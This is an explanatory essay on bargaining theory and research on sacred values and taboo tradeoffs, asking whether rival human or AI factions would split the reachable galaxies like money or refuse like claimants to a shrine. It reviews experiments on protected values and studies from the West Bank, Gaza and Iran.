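# Sacred values, taboo tradeoffs and indivisible stakes in bargaining over the cosmic future

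## What there is to divide, and why bargainers are expected to split it

Two heirs whose mother left $100,000 in a savings account may quarrel over who looked after her and who deserves more, but they can split the money at any point, down to the cent, and an heir who wants the piano can take less cash. Two faiths that claim the same shrine have a harder time. Either may take an offer of money for its claim as an insult. Half the shrine may be worth far less than half as much as the whole, or nothing. And leaders who have sworn for years never to give it up may no longer be able to back down.

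Bargaining theory, the part of economics and political science that studies how parties with opposed interests reach agreement or fail to, explains well how the heirs divide money. Psychologists have also studied cases like the shrine, which involve sacred values, which a community treats as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods such as money. Most of this research concerns human disputes on Earth, but a few philosophers and AI researchers have since asked what would happen if people or artificial agents gained the means to settle other galaxies and disagreed about what to do with them. One group might want wilderness, another as many happy minds as matter can support, and a third mainly to have Earth left alone. These groups have different value systems. A party's value system is whatever it ultimately wants, whether the party is a person, a community or an artificial agent.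 Would the groups divide the galaxies as heirs divide money, or would some treat their claim as the faiths treat the shrine?

### How much there is

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite even if the universe is not, because the expansion of space is accelerating, and light leaving Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that boundary at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the "affectable universe". Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie within it.

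Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit. Spacecraft slower than light would reach fewer, and the number falls steeply with speed because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or some 20 million galaxies. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and it may be impossible to use either. Ord also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, so the limits may be wrong if that model is wrong.

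The region shrinks so slowly that waiting loses very little of it. Each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion. Ten years of negotiation before the first launch would forfeit about two parts in a billion, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1%. Rival parties therefore have almost no physical reason to rush, and any hurry has to come from their fear of each other.

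### Why anyone would bargain over galaxies

Nobody can use a distant galaxy yet, so nobody fights over one. Most writers who expect this to change think the cause will be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They worry that whoever controls the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can) might gain a large enough lead to decide how the whole endowment is used.

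In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements in that race. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each has an even chance of winning, and Tomasik scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each side expects 50 from the race. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and to keep some copies of everything. If both sides score that arrangement at 60, both do better by accepting it. The 60s are invented, but the argument depends on the two aims not being exact opposites, so that each side can first give up what it values least. Tomasik expects the terms to follow power rather than fairness, with each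 side's share set roughly by its odds of winning.

The gains could be much larger than ten points. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future, describes a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into the utopia it wants, and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. By Ord's count, the majority gets one galaxy and the utilitarians get about 20 billion, yet each group gets a future close to the best it could have had. Forethought adds that groups may want different kinds of star system, or places nearer home, or resources sooner, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could write contracts nobody can break and find deals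 no human negotiator would notice. Forethought is less hopeful about values for which each additional galaxy counts as much as the last, and about parties who extort concessions by threatening to bring about what others abhor.

Several of these writers also think the deal has to come early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever reaches it first, because each prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. After the race, the winner no longer has that incentive. A party that values every unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the two prospects, so only the losses from racing would give it a reason to agree. Tomasik likewise thinks the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-copying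 probes leave. The factions could then allot regions to one another, or agree on a single mixed cargo to send everywhere, so that nobody would have a reason to grab extra territory. Early deals conflict with the common advice to put off lasting agreements until people have had time to reflect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that a rule of waiting would exclude some deals that benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out.

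"Bargaining" here can mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. The 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses the word this way, following the economist Thomas Schelling, and counts negotiations over norms for space settlement among its examples. Owners would still have something to negotiate after a first division. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* supposes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something that all of them value. Acting alone, each does better by choosing the simulations, but all of them do better if everyone switches to the shared good.

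People could also dispute the starting shares. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 critique of the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", objects to a future in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. People who started with little could see even a peaceful, voluntary split as illegitimate.

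These arguments concern agents and technologies that do not exist yet, but they rely on an older model that political scientists built to explain wars between states.

### The model

War is hard to explain if states are calculating, because both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Both would do better to agree at once to whatever the war would have settled and avoid those losses. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

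The version in Powell, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), takes the cost out of the prize itself. Call the parties A and B and let the prize have size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize whoever wins. On average, then:

- A gets p(1 − d) from fighting, and will accept any share at least that large.
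- B gets (1 − p)(1 − d), and will accept any share at least that large.

The two parties' expected payoffs from fighting add up to 1 − d. A peaceful division can distribute the full 1, so after each party has received what it could expect from a fight, d is left over. That surplus is the whole reason to expect a deal. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both parties prefer to fighting. Measured by A's share, it runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), so its width is d.

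If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and fighting wastes a share d = 0.2 of the prize's value, A needs at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B needs at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting, though at each end of the range one side is indifferent. If the prize were Ord's 20 billion galaxies, all of equal worth to both sides, that range would give A between 9.6 and 13.6 billion, and a fight would waste the equivalent of 4 billion. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.72 and 0.92. If d is 0.02 instead, with p still 0.6, the range narrows to between 0.588 and 0.608, but it doesn't close as long as fighting wastes anything.

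The arithmetic doesn't determine where in the range the parties will settle. In Powell's game, B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With the numbers above, B would offer 0.48, which A accepts, and keep 0.52. B would have got 0.32 from fighting, so B gains the entire surplus of 0.2. If A made the offer instead, A would keep 0.68. The model therefore predicts peace, but the terms can be quite lopsided.

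The usual explanations for why real bargainers fight still assume a divisible prize. One is that the two sides disagree about p. If both think they will probably win, their minimum demands can add up to more than the whole, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength. Another is that a deal may not hold once power shifts. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* give an example with two rounds of bargaining, in which a war in the first round settles both. If the two rounds count equally and the rising side's chance of winning will more than double between them, say from 0.3 to 0.7, the declining side does better to attack at once, even if its rival offers it the entire first-round prize.

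In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Powell's model to conflict between AI systems and people, and expects both problems to be severe because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in jumps. (Goldstein gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's minimum share; the most A can get is one minus that.) Goldstein also restricts the model to opponents of roughly comparable power. People who step on an anthill lose almost nothing in the conflict, and the ants have little to bargain with. The advice to divide the galaxies before anyone has won rests on the same reasoning.

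### Three assumptions behind the split

Shifting power and disagreement about the odds can disrupt bargaining between the heirs as easily as between anyone else. The shrine raises different difficulties, each of which contradicts an assumption in the calculation.

The model assumes that the parties will compare the prize with other goods. Sacred values enter the model as a refusal to make that comparison. In Fearon's version, the range runs from p minus A's cost of war to p plus B's cost of war, with each side's cost measured relative to the value it places on the prize. If A values the prize so highly that no loss of money or lives weighs against it, A's cost drops to zero and A will take nothing below p. If B feels the same way, the range shrinks to a point. Side payments, meaning compensation in some other good for giving up the disputed one, fail for the same reason. However, even a believer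 who ignores every other cost of fighting will mind damage to the shrine itself.

It also assumes that the prize can be divided. Suppose that A can have all of it or none. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, a deal has to give A between 0.48 and 0.68, and neither 0 nor 1 lies in that interval, so whichever side would get nothing prefers to fight. A good is indivisible here if it loses most or all of its worth to a claimant when it is divided or shared. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War. Two princes could in principle have reigned in turn, but doubtless nobody thought to suggest it. A claimant who refuses to halve a throne may still be willing to sell it. Fearon therefore doubts that many issues are indivisible in practice, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots.

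It also assumes that nobody gains by committing to refuse offers. A commitment binds one's future conduct in a way that others can see and that one cannot easily undo. If A can commit to rejecting anything under 0.65, B must choose between 0.35 and a fight worth 0.32 to it, so B gives in. But if B has meanwhile committed to holding out for 0.45, the two demands total 1.10, which no split can meet, and they fight, getting 0.48 and 0.32 on average. They fight even though the prize is divisible and neither side holds anything sacred. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments unavailable to humans, which would make such tactical refusal more important among AIs than it has been among states.

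Indivisible stakes, sacred values and tactical refusals can be hard to tell apart, because in each case the other side turns down a split that looks better than fighting. But a generous side payment may settle a dispute over an indivisible throne, while the same payment may offend a bargainer who holds the throne sacred. A tactician who refuses the payment may only be waiting for a bigger one, and has good reason to describe the refusal as a matter of principle.

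## Sacred values and taboo tradeoffs

Someone who refuses to trade something because it is sacred objects to being asked, unlike a bargainer who is holding out for more money. Psychologists have two standard definitions of sacred values, which differ slightly.

### A community's norm and a person's refusal

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with other values or trading it for them. Their examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, but also nonreligious values such as racial equality for liberals and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. A value can be sacred even if people don't live up to it, because the definition covers what a community professes. Tetlock and colleagues grant that members'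 actual choices may imply that the value has only finite worth to them.

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that a person resists trading off against other values, especially economic ones. It traces this resistance to rules about what a person may do, whatever the consequences. Researchers find out who holds such values by asking. In the study reported in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never. The students chose "never" 57% of the time. Only 28% ruled out eating tuna if the fishing boats kill many dolphins, while 90% ruled out a company dumping its trash in a local river.

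A student who would never eat that tuna has a protected value even if nobody else she knows agrees, while a community can hold a shrine sacred even though many of its members would privately sell it. This difference matters in negotiations, where an envoy with no protected values may still be unable to take money for the shrine because the people at home would punish the sale. One person's protected value can also upset a group decision. Baron and Leshner point out that if a single survey respondent says a forest is worth "infinitely much", the average is infinite, whatever everyone else said.

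### When comparing does the damage

Tetlock and colleagues think people refuse to compare some values partly because unlike things are hard to compare. They consider this explanation incomplete, since people compare apples with oranges whenever they shop and feel no shame about it. They borrow a further explanation from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which they call constitutive incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable in this sense when weighing one against the other undermines one of them.

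Raz's examples are marriage and friendship. Part of being someone's friend is that no sum of money would make you drop them. A person who works out such a sum has already become less of a friend, even if the sum is very high and nobody ever offers it. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, summarize this as "to compare is to destroy". Raz's claim is about friendship itself, but the psychologists need only the weaker claim that people believe comparison does this damage and judge each other accordingly.

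But the same people put prices on houses and haircuts, so we need to explain why money offends only in some settings. Fiske and Tetlock argue that people organise their relationships in four basic ways, each with its own idea of a proper exchange, and they use dinner as an example. A mother who cooks Thanksgiving dinner for her grown children expects affection and keeps no accounts (communal sharing). A colleague who has you over expects a dinner back at some point (equality matching, in which people count turns and favours). A guest at a president's state dinner should offer neither a hug nor a return invitation, but may leave more loyal (authority ranking, in which it matters who stands above whom but not by how much). People expect to pay only at a restaurant (market pricing, in which any mix of goods can be priced in terms of any other). A son who seriously asked his mother for the bill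 would hurt her, because he would be treating the meal as a purchase when she had meant it as an act of affection.

Cultures classify the same things differently. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours would happily help cultivate a field in return for beer and the same help later, but took an offer of wages as an insult, even though some of them worked for wages away from home. The Moose, a people of that country, were so struck by the French colonisers' habit of pricing everything that they told a story in which French parents kept accounts for their children and gave each one an itemised bill when they grew up. So one can't tell from a field or a shrine alone whether an offer for it will offend, and a buyer from another culture may sincerely think the offer generous.

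Fiske and Tetlock also expect charging for what others share to anger people more than sharing what others would sell, which may just seem nice. They present most of this as hypotheses, supported by invented examples and some pilot data.

### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

A routine tradeoff is between two ordinary goods, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. A taboo tradeoff exchanges something sacred for something ordinary. A tragic tradeoff is between two sacred values when only one can be kept.

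In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave students in Zurich taboo, tragic and routine choices. In one taboo scenario, the president of a flooded village had to choose between flood defences and a facelift for the village square. In one tragic scenario, the head of a company could afford either to make its Chinese factory safer for the workers or to cut the factory's pollution. The routine scenario was a choice of jobs. On a difficulty scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), 83 students rated the tragic choices 5.25, the routine one 2.89 and the taboo ones 2.34. A follow-up with 130 students found the same order.

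Taboo choices felt easier than routine ones, though in the original experiment they also felt slightly more unpleasant. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut, since one consideration settles the matter. Their scenarios can't quite establish that, because nearly everyone chose the flood defences, which might beat a prettier square on ordinary costs and benefits. The choice could have felt easy because one option was plainly better, whether or not a sacred value was at stake.

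### Outrage, and what hesitation costs

Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to others who make taboo tradeoffs. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups ranging from a Rand-Hayek study group to the Spartacist Youth League. Ninety had consistent enough views to classify: 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body parts for transplant, adoption rights for orphans and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. An index of outrage combined anger, harsh opinions of anyone who would permit the trade, and the wish to have nothing to do with such people. Outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

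The libertarians hardly minded the taboo trades, while the socialists disliked even some of the routine ones. There were only twelve libertarians, but the contrast was large, and it is consistent with a definition that ties sacredness to a particular community.

In the same experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested for what they call moral cleansing. They expected people who had merely thought about a taboo tradeoff to feel tainted and to reaffirm the value. They asked the students how willing they would be to help fight a (fictitious) ballot proposition to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of trades and half afterwards. Liberals who answered before averaged 4.35 and those who answered afterwards 5.68. For conservatives the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to the libertarians, who stayed near 2, or to the socialists, who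 were above 5 either way. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the students may not have felt tainted, and may simply have learned from the list that some people really want such markets.

The next experiment varied how long someone thinks about a taboo tradeoff. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo versions he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or keep the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions there was one liver, and he had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or he found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. Average outrage at him, whichever way he decided, was as follows:

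| | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life against money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child against another (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between children, but worse of him when he was choosing between a child and money. They were least outraged (1.51) when he saved Johnny at once and most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money, leaving Johnny to die. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought worse of him if he had hesitated. They were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign when he had agonised over the money (5.33) than when he hadn't (4.46).

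The story always paired slowness with difficulty, so we can't tell which one participants held against him. It also didn't mention that better equipment might save other patients. Mentioning this would have made the choice look like one between lives and other lives, and *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as a tragic or routine one.

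If an offer in Powell's bargaining game is too low, the other side rejects it, and neither is worse off for having discussed it. An offer of money for a shrine is riskier if people judge their leaders the way these participants judged Robert. It may anger the side that receives it, and a leader who takes a week to study the figures may lose standing at home even after saying no. The safe course for leaders is to refuse at once and in public, whatever they privately think of the price. Other parties then learn very little from the refusal about whether a deal was possible. This extrapolates well beyond a questionnaire about a hospital, but it suggests why such offers might be better made quietly, if at all.

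### Amounts and acts

Baron and Leshner report from earlier surveys that people with a protected value for forests tend to say losing a large forest is no worse than losing a small one, and that this quantity insensitivity is less common for values people are willing to trade. People who simply cared about forests an enormous amount should mind the larger loss more. Lim and Baron found quantity insensitivity among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, along with anger at violations and a tendency to deny that any tradeoff is necessary. Neither posturing nor strength of feeling alone seemed to explain the pattern. When Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, varied the number of harmful acts instead of the amount of harm, they found only a weak tendency to ignore the number.

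Holders of protected values also tend to judge what people do more harshly than what they let happen. They are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. They also care about their own part in a wrong even when it changes nothing. Baron and Spranca asked people to imagine the last share of a special stock offer in a company that does something they abhor. Someone else would buy the share if they didn't, and the purchase wouldn't affect the price. People with a protected value still tended to think that buying it was wrong.

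All this makes sense if the value is a rule, such as "do not destroy forests", rather than a quantity its holder wants to maximize. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) also gave people environmental choices, but found that protected values went with a preference for acting. Participants with such values more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. A rule can require action as well as forbid it, so Baron and Spranca's basic idea may still hold, but we can't assume that people with protected values will prefer inaction.

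Quantity insensitivity is the more awkward feature for a negotiator. The natural compromise over a forest is to log half of it, but someone who objects to logging half as strongly as to logging all of it gains nothing from that. The distinction between acts and omissions could help or hurt, depending on what a settlement requires people to do. A government might tolerate the loss of a shrine for decades but still refuse to sign a treaty that gives it away.

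### High prices, strict rankings and hard comparisons

A very high price is the most obvious thing to mistake for a sacred value. Fiske and Tetlock imagine an entrepreneur who offers $3,000,000 for a cemetery, corpses included, to turn into a horror amusement park attached to a brothel. She then raises the bid to $5,000,000 for the right to dig up the bodies as well. A clean test would raise the bid and change nothing else. Owners who were holding out for more would then be closer to selling, while owners who regard the graves as sacred would be no closer, and perhaps angrier. A refusal would still not be conclusive, because the owners might accept a larger sum that nobody has offered yet. Studies of protected values may not separate the two groups either, since *Big Data in Insurance* lists extremely high thresholds and outright refusal as two forms of the same resistance.

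Brain imaging provides some further evidence that the two differ. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two studies in which participants said how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Some frontal brain areas were less active when the values were sacred, which fits the idea that participants were weighing costs and benefits less. However, the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so the result may not hold for people in general.

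A strict ranking is harder to distinguish from a protected value. Baron and Leshner put protected values in economists' terms by saying that the rate at which another good can replace the protected one is infinite. Taken literally, that describes lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one. (Lexical priority also has odd consequences once every option carries some risk.) But someone who ranked forests above everything else in this way would want as much forest as possible, and so would cut down one forest to save two others like it, which many people with a protected value for forests would not do. The two also respond differently to the stock offer. Buying the share harms no forest, so a strict ranker buys it if the price is good. Strict rankers also have no reason to take offence at any offer, because they can simply compare it with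 the forest and say no.

Finally, a comparison may just be hard to make. In another of Fiske and Tetlock's examples, four people take turns driving each other to work, and a fifth asks to join. Because she has a Mercedes, she proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth. The others would find it awkward to decide whether a ride in her car is worth 8/5 of a ride in one of theirs, and they would also find the proposal somewhat offensive. But they all weighed comfort against cost when buying their own cars and took no offence then, so the difficulty of the comparison does not explain the offence. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, likewise describes people with protected values as unwilling rather than unable to make tradeoffs.

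Mediators need to know which of these they are dealing with. When two sides can't agree what a piece of farmland is worth, an independent valuation may settle the matter. If the land holds a shrine, the valuation is itself a taboo tradeoff, and a more careful valuation is likely to give more offence.

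## How firmly people hold sacred values when tested

Tetlock has argued that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred". People say they would never trade them away, but they find some way to compromise if refusing would lose them too much or compromising would gain them enough. A mediator who believed this would treat a refusal as a reason to look for a better offer. But much of the early evidence came from North American students judging invented cases, and people with a homeland at stake might not compromise so easily.

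### Adding money to a peace deal

For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people living in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they read about, and some, called "moral absolutists" in the paper, said that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about keeping all of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to their former homes inside Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

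Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, at random. One set for the settlers went like this:

- In the taboo deal, Israel gives up 99% of Judea and Samaria (the Israeli name for the West Bank) and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states, one Jewish and one Palestinian.
- In the version with money, the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
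- In the version with a symbolic concession, there is no money, but the Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return, "which is sacred to them".

When material incentives were added to a deal, settlers and students who were not absolutists reacted as a bargaining theorist would expect, with less anger and less support for violent opposition. Absolutists reacted with more of both. This is close to the clean test for the cemetery owners, in which only the bid rises. A settler holding out for a better price might think a billion dollars a year is too little, but would have no reason to like the deal less for including it.

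That doesn't prove that no offer would have been enough, since each experiment compared a single incentive with none. In two of the six, though, the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence, which is hard to improve on, and absolutists reacted badly to that as well. The team did vary the amount in a 2005 survey, which Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) describe in *Psychology out of the Laboratory*. Palestinians judged whether a "martyr's" family could acceptably request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. They generally thought not, and the larger the sum, the less acceptable they found it. (A family that asks for a million may also just look greedier.)

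The symbolic concession had the opposite effect from the money. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518) and cut the odds that an absolutist settler would express intense support for a violent response to a quarter (0.25). Among absolutist refugees, it roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack (0.519). If a quarter of the students and a quarter of the settlers would otherwise have reacted in these ways, the concession would bring those shares down to about 15% and 8%. Ginges and colleagues give no odds ratios for the money, so we can't easily say which effect was larger.

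The concession gave settlers no practical benefit, because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel. Such concessions also didn't make participants more confident that a deal would bring peace, so a hidden benefit probably doesn't explain the drop in anger.

The 2011 review by Ginges and colleagues lists further studies in which offering money backfired: among Indonesian madrasa students, among Indian Muslims over Kashmir and Hindus over the Babri Mosque, and in Iran. Researchers from the same circle ran all of these studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would carry more weight.

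### Asking people to think again

Baron and Leshner suspected that many refusals were overgeneralisations. Someone may agree that nothing could justify sacrificing a rainforest, for example, without thinking of a cure for malaria. So after the Philadelphia students had said "never" to 57% of the situations, the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would make each of the situations they had refused acceptable. They could do this for 53% of their refusals, and for 79% of those about tuna and dolphins. But only 23% of the counterexamples changed a student's answer, and the exercise removed 10% of all refusals.

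Later online experiments gave mixed results. In one, people who found a counterexample dropped their refusal 40% of the time, compared with 5% for those who didn't, but the overall refusal rate only fell from 57% to 54%. In another, some participants reconsidered only half of their answers. Refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the items they reconsidered and stayed level on the rest (46% and 47%). When Baron and Leshner offered ten possible answers, including one that allowed exceptions to a general rule, participants still said in 38% of cases that they could imagine no acceptable situation, so a lack of room for qualifications is probably not the only reason people say "never" on questionnaires.

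In another test, of what happens when two protected values conflict, 52 people imagined being the US president and having to cut programmes such as famine relief in Africa or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes were protected, participants put one ahead of the other in 53% of cases and trimmed both in 35%, compared with 57% and 45% when neither was protected. Neither difference was statistically significant. But when both programmes were protected, people more often said that it was wrong to cut one to spare the other (34% against 15%) and that a president can always avoid such choices (23% against 12%), though that seems too optimistic.

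The sixth experiment took the idea of infinite value literally. If a loss is infinitely bad, then a one-in-a-million chance of it is infinitely bad too, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ran from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from higher farm profits to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only with no harm at all, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, participants approved the wheat this often:

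| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who ruled out any harm still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the risk was one in ten million. Some may have rounded that risk down to zero, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because approval was also higher at one in 100,000 than at one in 1,000. However, most answers from people with protected values rejected even the smallest risk, even though the benefit was certain.

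The last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, for issues such as dolphins dying in tuna nets and ten-year-olds working in a garment factory. Participants with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. They accepted less as the number or the probability rose, and these effects did not differ significantly from those for ordinary values. This is hard to reconcile with the insensitivity to quantity that people with protected values profess when asked directly. The format may partly explain the result, since a table of sixteen graded combinations encourages graded answers.

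Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The results for risk and amount support this better than the results for counterexamples, which left most refusals unchanged.

### What people would trade, and for what

These two sets of results may be compatible, although they appear to conflict. In the experiment where participants reconsidered some of their answers, they were challenged on 51 refusals and abandoned 17. In nine of those 17, the participant had in mind a benefit that was more of the same good, such as losing one species to save others. In six it was a different good, such as saving human lives at the expense of species, and in two the participant didn't specify. Nobody was offered money for a particular forest. The most common change was therefore a willingness to give up some of what they valued to keep more of it.

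Ginges and colleagues deny that sacred values have infinite worth, and they expect people to weigh one against another when they must. A settler might be furious at an offer of a billion dollars and still give up a hilltop to save lives. The settlers never answered a question about that trade, and no enemy offered the Philadelphia students money to give up their values.

"Pseudosacred" also combines two claims, that people would give in if the offer were good enough and that each improvement in the offer brings them closer to giving in. The experiments in the West Bank and Gaza count against the second claim, at least for absolutists offered material benefits, but leave the first mostly open. Baron and Leshner offer some support for the first, but in cases about dolphins and wheat, where nobody's home was at stake.

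*Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) suggests why the same person might look rigid in one test and flexible in another. People with strong moral values care a great deal about both rules and consequences, so their judgment can depend on which they are focusing on. An offer of cash probably draws their attention to the rule against selling, while a request to imagine worthwhile benefits draws it to consequences.

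*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to combining the two approaches, because it used Baron and Spranca's survey question to identify sacred values and then added incentives to a deal. The study recruited 1,418 Iranians online, 56% of them living in Iran. Fourteen percent said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. Under the deal, both Iran and Israel would surrender their nuclear energy facilities to the United Nations. Some participants read that Iran would also get $40 billion, and others that a refusal would bring more sanctions. The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. Among people who held the programme sacred, these additions lowered approval of the deal and made them expect more anger from other Iranians. The result held after the researchers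 allowed for suspicion that the deal was a trick. The rest of the sample didn't react to the additions. This is odd, because ordinary bargainers should welcome $40 billion.

Another 579 Iranians read the same deals about nuclear weapons. Almost as many (13%) gave the absolute answer, but neither money nor threats made a significant difference to them. Perhaps incentives don't always backfire among people who answer "never". However, only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, and the difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant, so it may be noise. In a smaller study, *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues had already found that money increased disapproval, but they didn't separate energy from weapons.

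When lives are at stake on both sides of a choice, most people seem able to compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, described a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs no civilians, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, every four civilians sacrificed save about six soldiers. Each of 1,745 participants judged 21 versions of this dilemma, with different numbers, in two settings. Seventy-one percent chose an intermediate option at least once, sacrificing some civilians but not all.

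Those answers were also surprisingly consistent. Choices contradict each other when one implies that a person prefers one outcome to another and a later one implies the reverse. Random answers to the 21 versions produced a median of 61 contradictions, but more than 70% of participants produced none in a given setting. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose theory treats the prohibition on harming bystanders as non-negotiable, objected that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that it still can't explain compromises this consistent. Participants belonged to neither country, though, and nobody offered them money for a civilian's life. The experiment shows flexibility about a tragic tradeoff but didn't test taboo ones.

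### Before and during the Gaza war

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, looked for deals that Israelis and Palestinians would both prefer to the status quo. In spring 2022 they surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis. A deal could change or keep each of eight issues, including settlements, borders, capitals and prisoners, which makes 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of these deals and then placed the status quo in the ranking. The researchers estimated from these rankings that both peoples would prefer 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. In all 55, the Palestinians would recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people.

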